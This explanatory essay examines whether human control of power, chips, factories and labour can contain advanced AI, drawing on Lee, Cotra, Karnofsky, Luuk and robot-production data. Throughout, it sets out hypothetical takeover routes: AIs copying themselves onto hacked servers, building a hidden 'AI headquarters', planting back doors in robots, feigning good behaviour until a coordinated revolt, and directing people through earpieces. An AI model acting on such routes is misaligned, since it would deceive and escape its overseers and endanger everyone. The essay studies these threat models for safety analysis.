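# Can human control of the physical world keep advanced AI contained?

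## What does physical control over AI mean?

Physical control over artificial intelligence (AI) is people's practical ability to operate, withhold and switch off the machines, energy, materials and labour that AI systems need to run or to act on the world. People currently have nearly all of this control. They run the power stations, make the chips and repair the cables. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much safety this control provides, and for how long.

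One side argues that nobody takes over the world by intelligence alone, and that an AI system, however clever, starts with no factories, weapons or repair crews of its own. In this view, people can contain even a hostile system as long as they keep control of those things. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, holds roughly this position. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he says a rogue AI would have a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies.

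The other side replies that AI would not have to seize physical control, because firms, states and individuals will each do better by letting AI run more of their equipment. Each decision to do so reduces human control. After enough of these decisions, people can no longer take that control back, so they lose its protection before any AI system has done anything hostile.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do, though definitions vary. In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares OpenAI's definition ("highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work") with Wikipedia's, which requires human-level ability at virtually all cognitive tasks. She finds the term so vague that she tries to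 avoid it. A system could also meet a definition based on cognitive tasks without being able to do physical work, such as changing a fuse, and that omission matters a good deal for the question of containment.

Today's AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A training process adjusts those strengths over an enormous number of examples until the model performs well. The resulting numbers, called model weights, are stored in a file that people can copy like any other. The first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert contributors. Running a finished model, called inference, takes far fewer chips. Controlling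 AI through hardware therefore means controlling both training and inference, which are rather different tasks. Closing the giant training centres would delay the next model, but copies of the last one could keep running in many smaller places.

A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, and it need not be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Whether errors of this kind would turn a far more capable system against people is an open question, but the argument about physical control doesn't depend on the answer. Lee accepts that developers may never be able to make AI models reliably follow human values, but he doubts that a misaligned model would become powerful enough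 to kill everyone.

Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting power over humanity, whether or not people survive. Much of the literature uses the broader term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) defines this strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It adds that even a permanent loss of control would not always end in extinction. People might survive but have little influence.

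AI systems may need less physical control to take over than to survive human extinction. They could kill everyone and keep running only if they were already self-sufficient, which is Cotra's term for AI that, with its supporting industry, could maintain and copy itself if every human died. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and stay in control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. A speculative forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, describes a similar scenario in which AI governs secretly through human puppets while it builds up its robots. If that is right, AI's need for human labour protects people much better against extinction than against takeover, because AI systems would have a reason to keep the workers they need alive but no reason to obey them.

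### Network access and physical control

Many everyday restraints on AI are limits on software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's access (the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or a cloud account) from its permissions (what it may do there, such as run code or move money). Physical control concerns who can operate, withhold or cut off the equipment at the other end of those channels.

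An AI can have network access or physical control without the other. A chatbot with internet access may have no machine to move, while a controller inside a power station may run the turbines with no outside connection. Once engineers connect a plant's controls to a network, though, access to the network may also give an AI some control over the plant. This is presumably why the same report adds a third factor, criticality, which is the importance of the systems an AI touches, such as energy grids.

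Having people on site does not settle who is in control either. A reader commenting on one of Lee's essays at Understanding AI gave the example of an Amazon warehouse, where staff pick and pack goods as the software directs. The reader suggested that a rogue AI that got into that software could send any goods anywhere without the workers noticing. This is conjecture, and Lee's side can fairly answer that misdirected parcels are a long way from world conquest. Still, it seems right that people can do all the physical work while making very few of the decisions.

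### Four layers

It helps to divide physical control into layers, since people could lose one and keep another.

1. The machines AI runs on: chips, the data centres that house them, and the electricity and cooling they need from minute to minute.
2. The machines AI can move: robots, vehicles, weapons, and the controls of factories, power plants and grids.
3. The industry that makes and repairs both. For chips alone, Cotra follows it from mines of high-purity quartz through silicon wafers to lithography machines, which etch the circuits, and then on to the buildings and power sources that finished chips require.
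4. The people who do the physical work in all of this. In a published debate, Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, mention miners, loggers and the technicians who climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable. Cotra's guess, which she offers as no more than that, is that today's AI systems need tens of millions of such people.

These layers work at different speeds. Cutting the power stops a data centre quickly, but refusing to make spare parts has no effect until the old parts wear out, which could take years. A government might also keep control of the first layer but lose a dangerous part of the second, by guarding its data centres closely while giving AI command of its drones.

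Writers disagree partly because they don't always have the same layer in mind. A reply beneath the Understanding AI essay, apparently by Lee, recommends keeping AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure. That advice is about the machines AI can move. Cotra's questions about self-sufficiency are mostly about industry and workers, so someone could fully accept the reply's advice and still worry about robots in chip plants.

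### How control passes from people to AI

A handover is a transfer of physical control from people to AI that people cannot readily reverse. It can happen without anyone noticing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or strong trust in its judgement. A handover can happen entirely through passive loss.

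In a hypothetical electricity grid, an AI at first only advises the engineers. It forecasts demand and suggests which plants to run, and the engineers read the suggestions and give the orders. If they switched the AI off, their work would be harder and the grid might cost more to run.

Later the AI operates the grid itself, opening and closing breakers and raising and lowering output, while staff watch and can override it. People still have control, but that control now depends on whether the staff can tell when to step in and have practised running the system by hand.

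Some years later, the override is still there, but nobody could use it without blacking out the region. The company has cut the control-room staff, and the engineers who knew how to balance supply and demand manually have retired. The grid now has many batteries and small generators that need adjusting faster than any human team could manage. Little has changed on paper, because the remaining staff have the same legal authority and the same button as before.

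*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The engineers in the last stage have lost control in this sense. They can still choose a goal, such as running the grid without the AI, but they no longer have the means to achieve it.

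People could reach that stage long before AI can do without them. In another essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by asking how far output in a sector would fall if all the people left. She writes that the answer is still 100 per cent in every major sector, but points out that the loss from removing the machines is a separate quantity. Farm machinery produces nothing without farmers, yet farmers would probably lose well over 90 per cent of their yields without machinery. Likewise, the AI running the fully automated grid still needs crews to mend the lines, but people cannot supply power without the AI. AI's continued need for human workers therefore does not show that people are safely in charge.

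### Three claims

Three claims tend to run together in this debate, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The most modest claim is that AI cannot take over today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supported this claim in February 2026, when it judged that the systems of that time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It said that loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that gave the system the opportunity to do so. It added that the relevant capabilities were still improving.

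A stronger claim is that AI cannot take over while people hold physical control. One of Lee's readers at Understanding AI thought it hubristic to suppose that anything short of the laws of physics could constrain a superintelligence. In the debate with Lee, Cotra would not rule out that very advanced systems could direct laboratory work towards tiny self-replicating machines, and so bypass much of the industry that people now run. The claim would also become true by definition if every successful takeover counted as proof that people had already lost physical control. To be testable, it needs a definition of "hold" that someone could check beforehand, such as whether the staff can run the grid for a month with the AI switched off.

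Most of the disagreement is about the third claim, that people can hold physical control indefinitely. The apparent reply from Lee concedes that putting AI in charge of everything would mean trouble if it turned against people, and that people may lack the foresight and discipline to avoid doing so. Cotra expects AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers to race to automate themselves once AI can do the work. Both sides think a general handover would be dangerous, but they differ over whether people will refrain from it, which depends on incentives and politics at least as much as on machines.

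### What would count as lasting

A defender of physical control might not need to show that it can last indefinitely. A few decades might be enough if control only has to hold until researchers learn to build AI they can trust, but it would have to be permanent if they never learn. In a debate with Lee, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate was fifty years, with less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty. If Lee is right, AI will probably need human workers for a couple of generations, whatever anyone decides. If Cotra is right, that need could end within a decade, and control would then depend on deliberate restraint alone.

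Another question is whether control must hold in every country. Chin and colleagues stress that control is always relative to who has it, so one government's firm control of its own grid and army is little evidence that its neighbour controls theirs. The issue came up in practical form when one of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would always need people to maintain them. Another reader preferred a milder rule that only on-site operators could control repair robots. The reply was that some people would always gain by breaking a rule, so the majority must be able to detect violations anywhere in the world, and a wireless connection is much harder to detect than a dexterous hand.

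Another test is cost. The reader who wanted the ban admitted that its cost would be huge. Another objected that keeping AI and robotics out of the physical world would forgo so much productivity that it would cost more than solving alignment, though he gave no figures and conceded that alignment might fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off, in which restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits and permitting it widely may increase the risk. Cost also affects the other two tests, because the more a restriction costs those who keep it, the more a firm or country stands to gain by being the first to drop it.

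## Why might physical control be enough to prevent a takeover?

Timothy B. Lee was making the case for physical control by the spring of 2023. In a conversation that May, Wright and Lee (2023), in *Is AI Anxiety Overblown?*, discussed how exactly an AI would take over and why Lee doubted that it would. Lee's essay for Understanding AI, *Why I'm not worried about AI taking over the world*, is a reply to people he calls singularists. They expect a "fast takeoff", in which an AI improves from roughly human ability to something far beyond it within days or weeks, and then overpowers everyone. Put as steps, Lee's answer is roughly this:

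1. Controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources as well as intelligence.
2. A rogue AI would start out with none of those things.
3. If it tried to acquire them on a scale that mattered, people would notice and stop it.
4. People should therefore keep AI out of weapons and other key infrastructure. If they do, a hostile AI has no way to take over.

One attraction of this argument is that it doesn't require anyone to understand what goes on inside an AI model. In the Faster, Please! interview *Why all your biggest fears about AI ... might be wrong*, Lee said he didn't know what test or legal standard could identify a dangerous language model. He preferred to ask how a rogue AI could do harm and put safeguards at those points. For example, he wanted a person in the loop for automated weapons, and controls on laboratories so that no automated system could order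 a pathogen. He accepted that AI might kill everyone in two ways, through nuclear missiles that someone had foolishly connected to the internet or through a newly designed virus, but he thought care over missiles and laboratories would address both risks.

The claim that a rogue AI starts with nothing is true only if nobody has put it in charge of anything. An AI that already runs a port or a fleet of drones when it goes wrong starts with substantial resources. The claim therefore depends on people following the advice to keep AI out of key infrastructure. If they stop, most of the argument that physical control can prevent a takeover no longer holds.

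### An AI with a trillion dollars

A reader told Lee that he hadn't addressed the strongest opposing case, an essay by Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes. Lee replied that he knew the essay but couldn't accept its suggestion that AI systems could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. To test the idea, he generously assumed an AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked what it would do.

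An AI trying to take over might start by building factories for killer robots. But almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the plant is for. The AI also has to recruit a large, skilled workforce. Those workers will realise what they are making, some will tell the government, and the government will probably close the plant before it produces a dangerous number of robots.

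If the AI built its factories on a remote Pacific island, it would face fewer inspectors, but the island would have no port or airport, and building them might take years before work on the factories could begin. Recruiting would be even harder there, and the US government would probably notice large deliveries to a place where nobody used to live. The AI could instead pay people to run small secret workshops around the world, but Lee thinks these would produce mostly small arms, and that a global war requires heavy equipment. He admits that a superintelligence might think of something he can't, but concludes that any non-state actor building a top-tier military would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

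Lee's argument is persuasive about the case it covers. Each plan sacrifices either scale or secrecy, and a larger budget doesn't obviously change that. But Lee's AI is an outsider that builds a recognizable arsenal from scratch. A company that makes drones for ordinary customers already has permits and a workforce, and its production wouldn't look suspicious. Karnofsky mentions a version of this in which AI systems work with unwitting people to manufacture large numbers of robots that contain back doors, so the AI has to hide some code, which is much easier than hiding a factory.

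Lee's main historical example is a 2015 cyberattack in which Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's electricity grid. The engineers who ran the grid bypassed the computers and turned the power back on within a few hours. Lee told Faster, Please! that there are very few cases of hackers causing large physical problems, because the physical world is complicated and fairly robust. The example supports him, but the recovery depended on staff who could run the grid without the computers. The engineers in the hypothetical grid described earlier had lost that ability, so the same attack would have gone much worse for them.

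In another example, a reader compared AI's arrival to that of Europeans in North America. A reply, probably Lee's, argued that Europeans were not inherently cleverer than the people they met. Apart from the diseases they carried, their advantage was the cannons and muskets they brought, and without any modern tools they would have needed decades to make guns. That seems right, and it supports the claim that power takes more than intelligence. But it is also an argument about delay, because the settlers in the example eventually get their guns.

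### Karnofsky's army of copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky asks who would win if AI systems attacked people, leaving aside whether they would want to. His main scenario involves enormous numbers of AI systems about as capable as skilled people working remotely, so it doesn't rely on superintelligence.

AI systems could be this numerous because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that trained it could then do 10^16 seconds of its work, enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. He adapted the figures from an earlier report by Cotra and offers them as a simplified example, so the exact total is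 not reliable. Even if it is wrong, whoever trains such a system can immediately run a great many copies, and the copies can earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky accepts that people could switch off the servers and that this would hinder the AIs. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might own it on paper, making the danger hard for the authorities to recognise. Or the AIs might take over a company's servers from within while appearing to do the company's work. Once they had a headquarters, the AIs would buy more property and develop weapons, until governments hesitated to attack the headquarters, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

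He also doubts that warning signs would be enough to save people. He says people in revolutions and civil wars can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together. Like most would-be rebels, the AIs would behave well because an isolated revolt fails, so Lee's vigilant officials might see nothing worth reporting until it was too late. But a reader at Understanding AI expected people to drop their quarrels and unite as soon as anyone suspected a plot, and in a reply, someone who may be Lee agreed that a shared enemy is a powerful force. Both views could be true, since people can unite against a plot only once they have noticed it.

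How much of this holds up against Lee's trillion-dollar test depends on which of Karnofsky's two scenarios we consider. In the one Karnofsky thinks most likely, people create huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable and let them operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. Lee's objection has little force here because people have already ignored his advice. He could accept the scenario and say that it shows why people should follow that advice.

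In the other scenario, which is a fairer test, people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, and a single AI breaks into enough servers to copy itself, makes money and recruits a few helpers. Karnofsky thinks this world is in many ways more dangerous, because the escaped AI would find plenty of computing power and few rivals for it. But it would still have to turn money and servers into factories and weapons, and he says little about how it would do so beyond buying property and building. It would still have to deal with permits, suspicious workers and conspicuous deliveries. Lee's argument seems stronger here, unless the AI can find a weapon that needs very little industry or a way to gain power without war.

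### Taking over without killing everyone

Lee mostly has conquest or extinction in mind. A reader described a rogue AI that caused traffic jams, misdirected goods and kept people from polling places. A reply that reads like Lee's said it was hard to see how this would lead to taking over the world. Another reply said that unpredictable effects on politics were a very different claim from "literal human extinction". The claims do differ, but a takeover does not require extinction, and Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes people being "enslaved or forcibly contained" as well as killed.

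An AI that keeps people alive could use their labor instead of replacing them with robots. In their debate, Cotra and Lee considered a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces they wear. Lee agreed that this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, not the thousand Cotra had suggested, and he doubted that people would put up with it.

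His objection here is about obedience. The AI in this example has plenty of workers, as long as they follow orders. To stop it, people must know who is giving the orders, and enough of them must refuse at the same time, which people do not always manage against human rulers.

### How far can intelligence replace industry?

Some writers think a superintelligence would need far less industry than people do. Karnofsky summarises the abilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines for such a system, including inventing weapons that are quick and cheap to build but powerful enough to defeat human armies. An AI with such a weapon wouldn't need permits or heavy equipment. A lethal virus is the obvious candidate, and Lee doesn't call it impossible. But if the AI still needed people to run power stations, releasing the virus would destroy its own workforce. Threatening to release it might work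 better, and Lee's main remedy, regulating laboratories, would have to work before the AI could make that threat.

Cotra's tiny self-replicating machines would go further and replace much of industry. Lee didn't rule them out. He said that smart enough AI would probably "figure something out", but that it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. He compared the problem to building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in several ways, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine with a bird's energy efficiency that can land on a branch. Human hands, which can work for hours and heal when cut, may be similarly hard to replicate.

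He also raised tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and learning from its mistakes. Unlike the first answer, the second doesn't require people to hand over the knowledge, but it depends on how much faster a very intelligent system would learn from trial and error.

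This question is hard to argue about without some limit on what intelligence can do, since one can answer any obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way round it. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out in the probability-free zone of our imaginations". Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* is closer to Lee's position and bases its case against extinction partly on the many physical limits a rogue superintelligence would have to overcome. Neither establishes how tight those limits are, but Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has tried to work that out.

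### The competence circuit

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates three things that people often lump together. Intelligence (I) is skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right, given the same information and computing budget. Knowledge (K) is usable know-how for the task. Control (C) is the set of actions the system can carry out with the permissions, tools and physical access it has. This is the AI's control, so it grows as people hand theirs over. He scores each from 0 to 1 and combines them in what he calls the competence circuit:

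Competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term stands for acting on new discoveries, the second for following known procedures, and the third for the effect of having access at all. With no control, every term is zero. An AI with the highest possible intelligence, half the knowledge it needs and very little control (I = 1, K = 0.5, C = 0.1) scores 0.2. A rather stupid system with the same knowledge and nearly complete control (I = 0.1, K = 0.5, C = 0.9) scores about 1.4.

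This is weaker support for Lee than it looks, because Luuk chose the formula to fit assumptions he had already made, including that control limits what knowledge can achieve and that control can do damage without much understanding. Under the formula, a small increase in control always adds at least as much competence as an equal increase in intelligence, so the formula can't be evidence that control matters more. Luuk describes it as an accounting device, not a calibrated law. The evidence has to come from examples, such as his leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm with it.

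His argument about the speed of discovery has more content. A researcher, human or artificial, faces a pool of ideas of which only a fraction, r, would work. With probability β the researcher picks the best idea available, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of choosing a useful idea is then

β + (1 − β)r

Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a "superintelligent" one. If one idea in a hundred works, their chances of picking a useful one are 10.9 and 90.1 per cent, so the superintelligent agent makes progress about eight times as fast. This advantage grows as good ideas become rarer, but it can never exceed nine times (0.9 divided by 0.1). If nearly all ideas work, the advantage almost disappears, because even random choices usually succeed.

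Luuk then simulated agents working through a set of discoveries, some of which they couldn't test until they had made others. Each test took one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In some runs, he added an approval delay to ten of the steps that the most other steps depended on.

| Setting | Time for regular agent | Time for superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
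| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The delays removed much of the superintelligent agent's advantage. Because it wasted little time on bad ideas, waiting for permission took up a larger share of its total time. Even an agent that always chose the best available idea could not do the physical work quickly. It needed 902 units, compared with 9.4 in the digital setting.

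The ceiling of nine offers limited reassurance because it is the ratio of two numbers that Luuk picked. When he set the weaker agent's β at 0.0009, the ceiling rose to 1,000, and nobody knows what value would describe human scientists. A rival that worked nine times faster, doing ninety years of research in ten, would also be a serious problem even without a fast takeoff.

The slowness of the physical runs also depends on the assumption that a test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. Luuk calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment". A cleverer researcher might design one experiment to settle several questions, or replace a slow experiment with a faster one. Luuk answers that new methods need testing too, at the usual speed. But he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that his simulation leaves this out. This is a serious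 omission, because better instruments are one of the main things we would expect a superintelligence to invent.

The millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes might also get around slow experiments by running many at once. Luuk replies that this widens the search without shortening each test, and that later experiments often have to wait for earlier results. Experiments on that scale also need laboratories and permission to use them, which people could refuse. This seems a good answer as long as people still run the laboratories.

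The argument also barely covers dangers that need no new physical discovery. Luuk accepts that purely digital attacks could move fast, and that if existing knowledge is enough for a catastrophe, everything depends on how quickly an AI can gain access to the means. He also says that safety based on control is ultimately futile if, as some people believe, every sufficiently complex system has a flaw leading to its most important controls and a superintelligence would find it. He doesn't think they are right, because the AI would have to find the flaw, get what it needed to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and whether it could do all that depends on how people built the particular system.

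So the work partly supports Lee. It makes it less likely that an AI could invent its way past human industry in a few weeks if the inventions need slow physical tests, but it doesn't rule out an AI doing so over twenty years, particularly with people's help.

### Keeping AI out of charge

Lee's and Luuk's arguments both depend on people limiting what AI can operate. Luuk acknowledges that commercial pressure works against this, since customers want AI that can do many things and every approval step takes time. Karnofsky goes further and assumes that people will integrate AI throughout the economy because doing so is profitable.

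Lee may not disagree by much. One of his readers at Understanding AI quoted the novelist Neal Asher's account of a "Quiet War", in which AIs that people have long used in their own conflicts gradually take over communications and the computers that control weapons. When national leaders order attacks, nothing happens. In a reply apparently by Lee, he said that he and the reader were "saying the same thing". He still thought the right response was to keep AI out of charge of such systems rather than try to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI, but he conceded that "maybe we collectively won't have the foresight and discipline" to do it.

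## How much does AI still depend on human labour?

For now, AI depends on human labour, even if people lack the discipline to keep it out of charge. A government that carelessly gave an AI command of its power grid would still need crews to mend the lines, because no machine can yet do the whole job. This dependence protects people without requiring a treaty or foresight, and it will last at least until machines can replace the crews.

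### From the power station to the mine

An AI system needs electricity whenever it runs. People operate the power stations, balance the grid, and make and install replacement parts. If they all stopped work, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Technicians at data centres also replace faulty equipment and maintain the cooling.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, last about five to seven years. If that is right, an AI with plenty of electricity but no new chips would lose most of its GPUs within a decade.

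Replacing the chips is probably the hardest job in the chain. According to an essay from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, making them requires the world's purest metals, its most expensive machinery, many specialised engineers, and extreme cleanliness, because one speck of dust can ruin a whole production run. Much of this work happens in Taiwan. AI Impacts points out that each step has only a few key firms, and that other organisations have found it difficult to copy what those firms know.

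Chip plants need wafers and lithography machines, whose suppliers need metals, quartz, lorries and roads. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate in the magazine Asterisk, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. That seems right, and it is why any count of the people AI needs soon reaches the millions.

### If everyone died

AI Impacts argues that an AI starting from something like today's society would destroy itself if it killed everyone at once, because no one would be left to run the power grid or make its chips. This is a reply to writers on AI risk who imagine such a scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best known, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second.

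The AI might learn to do those jobs, but it couldn't be sure of its skills without testing them, and AI Impacts expects people to notice the tests. People might not discover that an AI was deceiving them about its goals, but it would be much harder for them to miss an AI running its own grid or chip plant. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly suggests that an independent robot industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, and that other countries might attack it before it was finished.

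An AI would have less need to hide tests of its skills if people want robots built, because it could run those tests openly at its owners' request. A company that ran a chip plant for a year with no staff would probably announce it, since automation is profitable, and few people would see it as practice for running the plant after human extinction.

A reader of the AI Impacts post objected that it overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. The objection has some merit. An AI that outlived humanity would inherit all the world's chips, solar panels and spare parts, and could shrink to whatever population they would support, so it wouldn't have to keep the whole modern economy going. Rooftop panels can work for 25 or 30 years, and chips that run cool and do little work should outlast those in a busy data centre. The AI could then spend decades relearning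 how to make chips, perhaps by slow, simple methods that are too expensive for any company to use today.

Without humans, an AI would still need robots that could do fiddly electrical work and repair each other. For example, many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, so robots would have to rewire them. The largest models might also run poorly on scattered chips. But an AI might survive with far less than a fully automated economy. The claim that killing everyone would kill the AI is very strong today, because robots can't do this work, but it may stop being true well before robots have replaced most workers.

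It also assumes that the AI cares about its own future. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might kill everyone and itself, just as some murderers also kill themselves, but notes that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power.

### Cotra's definition

People would certainly have lost the protection of AI's dependence on their labour by the time AI was self-sufficient. In a January 2026 essay, Cotra counts AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after everyone had died.

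This standard is demanding because it requires growth as well as survival. The AIs could fit some more copies on the same chips by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out and they would have to start mining and building. Later they would have to cope with shortages, pollution from their own factories and perhaps geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would take science well beyond what humans have reached. An AI that outlived humanity by running on salvaged chips would still fail her test until it learned to make new ones.

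An AI that knew how to run every power station in the world could still depend on human labour. If people had kept the physical work for themselves, there would be no robots in place when they died, and the AI might not manage to build them before the grid failed, although Cotra allows that it might find some creative way round the problem.

When AI becomes self-sufficient therefore depends partly on what people choose to automate. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work, because the industry is lightly regulated and already keen to automate itself. If she is wrong, and people keep robots out of power stations for decades, AI could surpass every human expert and still not be self-sufficient.

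She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in the January essay she thought it might arrive within five. She also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody is sure whether AI could manage without them. Anyone relying on AI's need for human labour as a safeguard might therefore not know when that need had ended.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) gives a more detailed list of requirements, with 21 technologies in five groups: hardware upkeep and copying, energy and resources, sensing, learning, and communication. It includes jobs that are easy to forget, such as stocking spare parts and keeping out the weather and animals. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked chatbots to rate how hard each technology would be to achieve with different amounts of human help. In most runs, they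 put the hardest ones, such as self-replication, more than a century away if AI had to develop them alone on Earth. With full human help, they estimated that many would take a few decades.

The list is more useful than the dates, although some of its items, such as ethical judgement, don't seem necessary for survival. Yamakawa ran the exercise five times and warns readers not to put too much trust in the predictions. In one of the two runs with Google's Gemini, the order was reversed, with the technologies easiest for AI to develop alone in space and hardest with people's full support. In the other four runs, the predictions were that human help makes everything quicker. This fits Cotra's view that AI would become self-sufficient largely because people had built the machinery for it.

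### Why Lee expects it to take longer

Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. He bases his forecast largely on the robots he has written about. Six years before making this forecast, he visited Starship, whose robots deliver lunches along pavements, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is now far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough, and he wasn't sure what had slowed their spread. He suspected the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the human labour needed to maintain them, and thin margins. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones.

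Cotra expects AI itself to shorten its dependence on human labour. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she said that AI better than the best human experts at any remote task would probably arrive in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, such systems could control enough machinery to run and repair chip factories and gather the raw materials. People could build the first of those machines.

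Human engineers had to solve all of Starship's problems, so we may not learn much from its history about how quickly a superhuman AI could solve similar ones. But greater intelligence would not obviously remove some of the delays Lee describes. For instance, he says that Waymo's driverless cars basically work, but that the company still needs years to build enough of them and get approval to run them.

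### Are the bodies or the brains at fault?

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but they are not very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, better software could make many of them useful almost at once.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Collier recalled the roboticist Rodney Brooks arguing that engineers don't have the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so lack the data to train a robot. She also mentioned a reply, that robots might manage with different senses, just as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

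*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives some support to Cotra's view. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since performed surgery remotely. Amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers with no sense of touch. In each case, a human brain makes up for a crude hand. This is good evidence that many jobs don't need a human hand, but it doesn't show that no job does. Binder also says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that it was slow or expensive.

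Lee conceded part of this. He thought that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, even if people had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. On his view, cost and reliability matter more than dexterity.

### Production, price and durability

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Most of the robots couldn't do much useful work, and buyers mainly wanted them for research or marketing.

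Shipments of humanoid robots reached about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up 272 per cent on a year earlier, according to Smart Analytics Global figures reported in TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70 per cent of shipments, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). The same article gives forecasts of 60,000 robots for the whole of 2026 and 500,000 by 2030.

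These counts are rough. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) credits the Chinese manufacturer Unitree with more than 7,000 robots in the first half of 2026, while TechNode gives about 5,900. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000 humanoids (Fortune, 2026), fewer than Epoch AI estimated. By any of these counts, the industry makes tens of thousands of humanoids a year, while tens of millions of people may be doing the work that AI needs.

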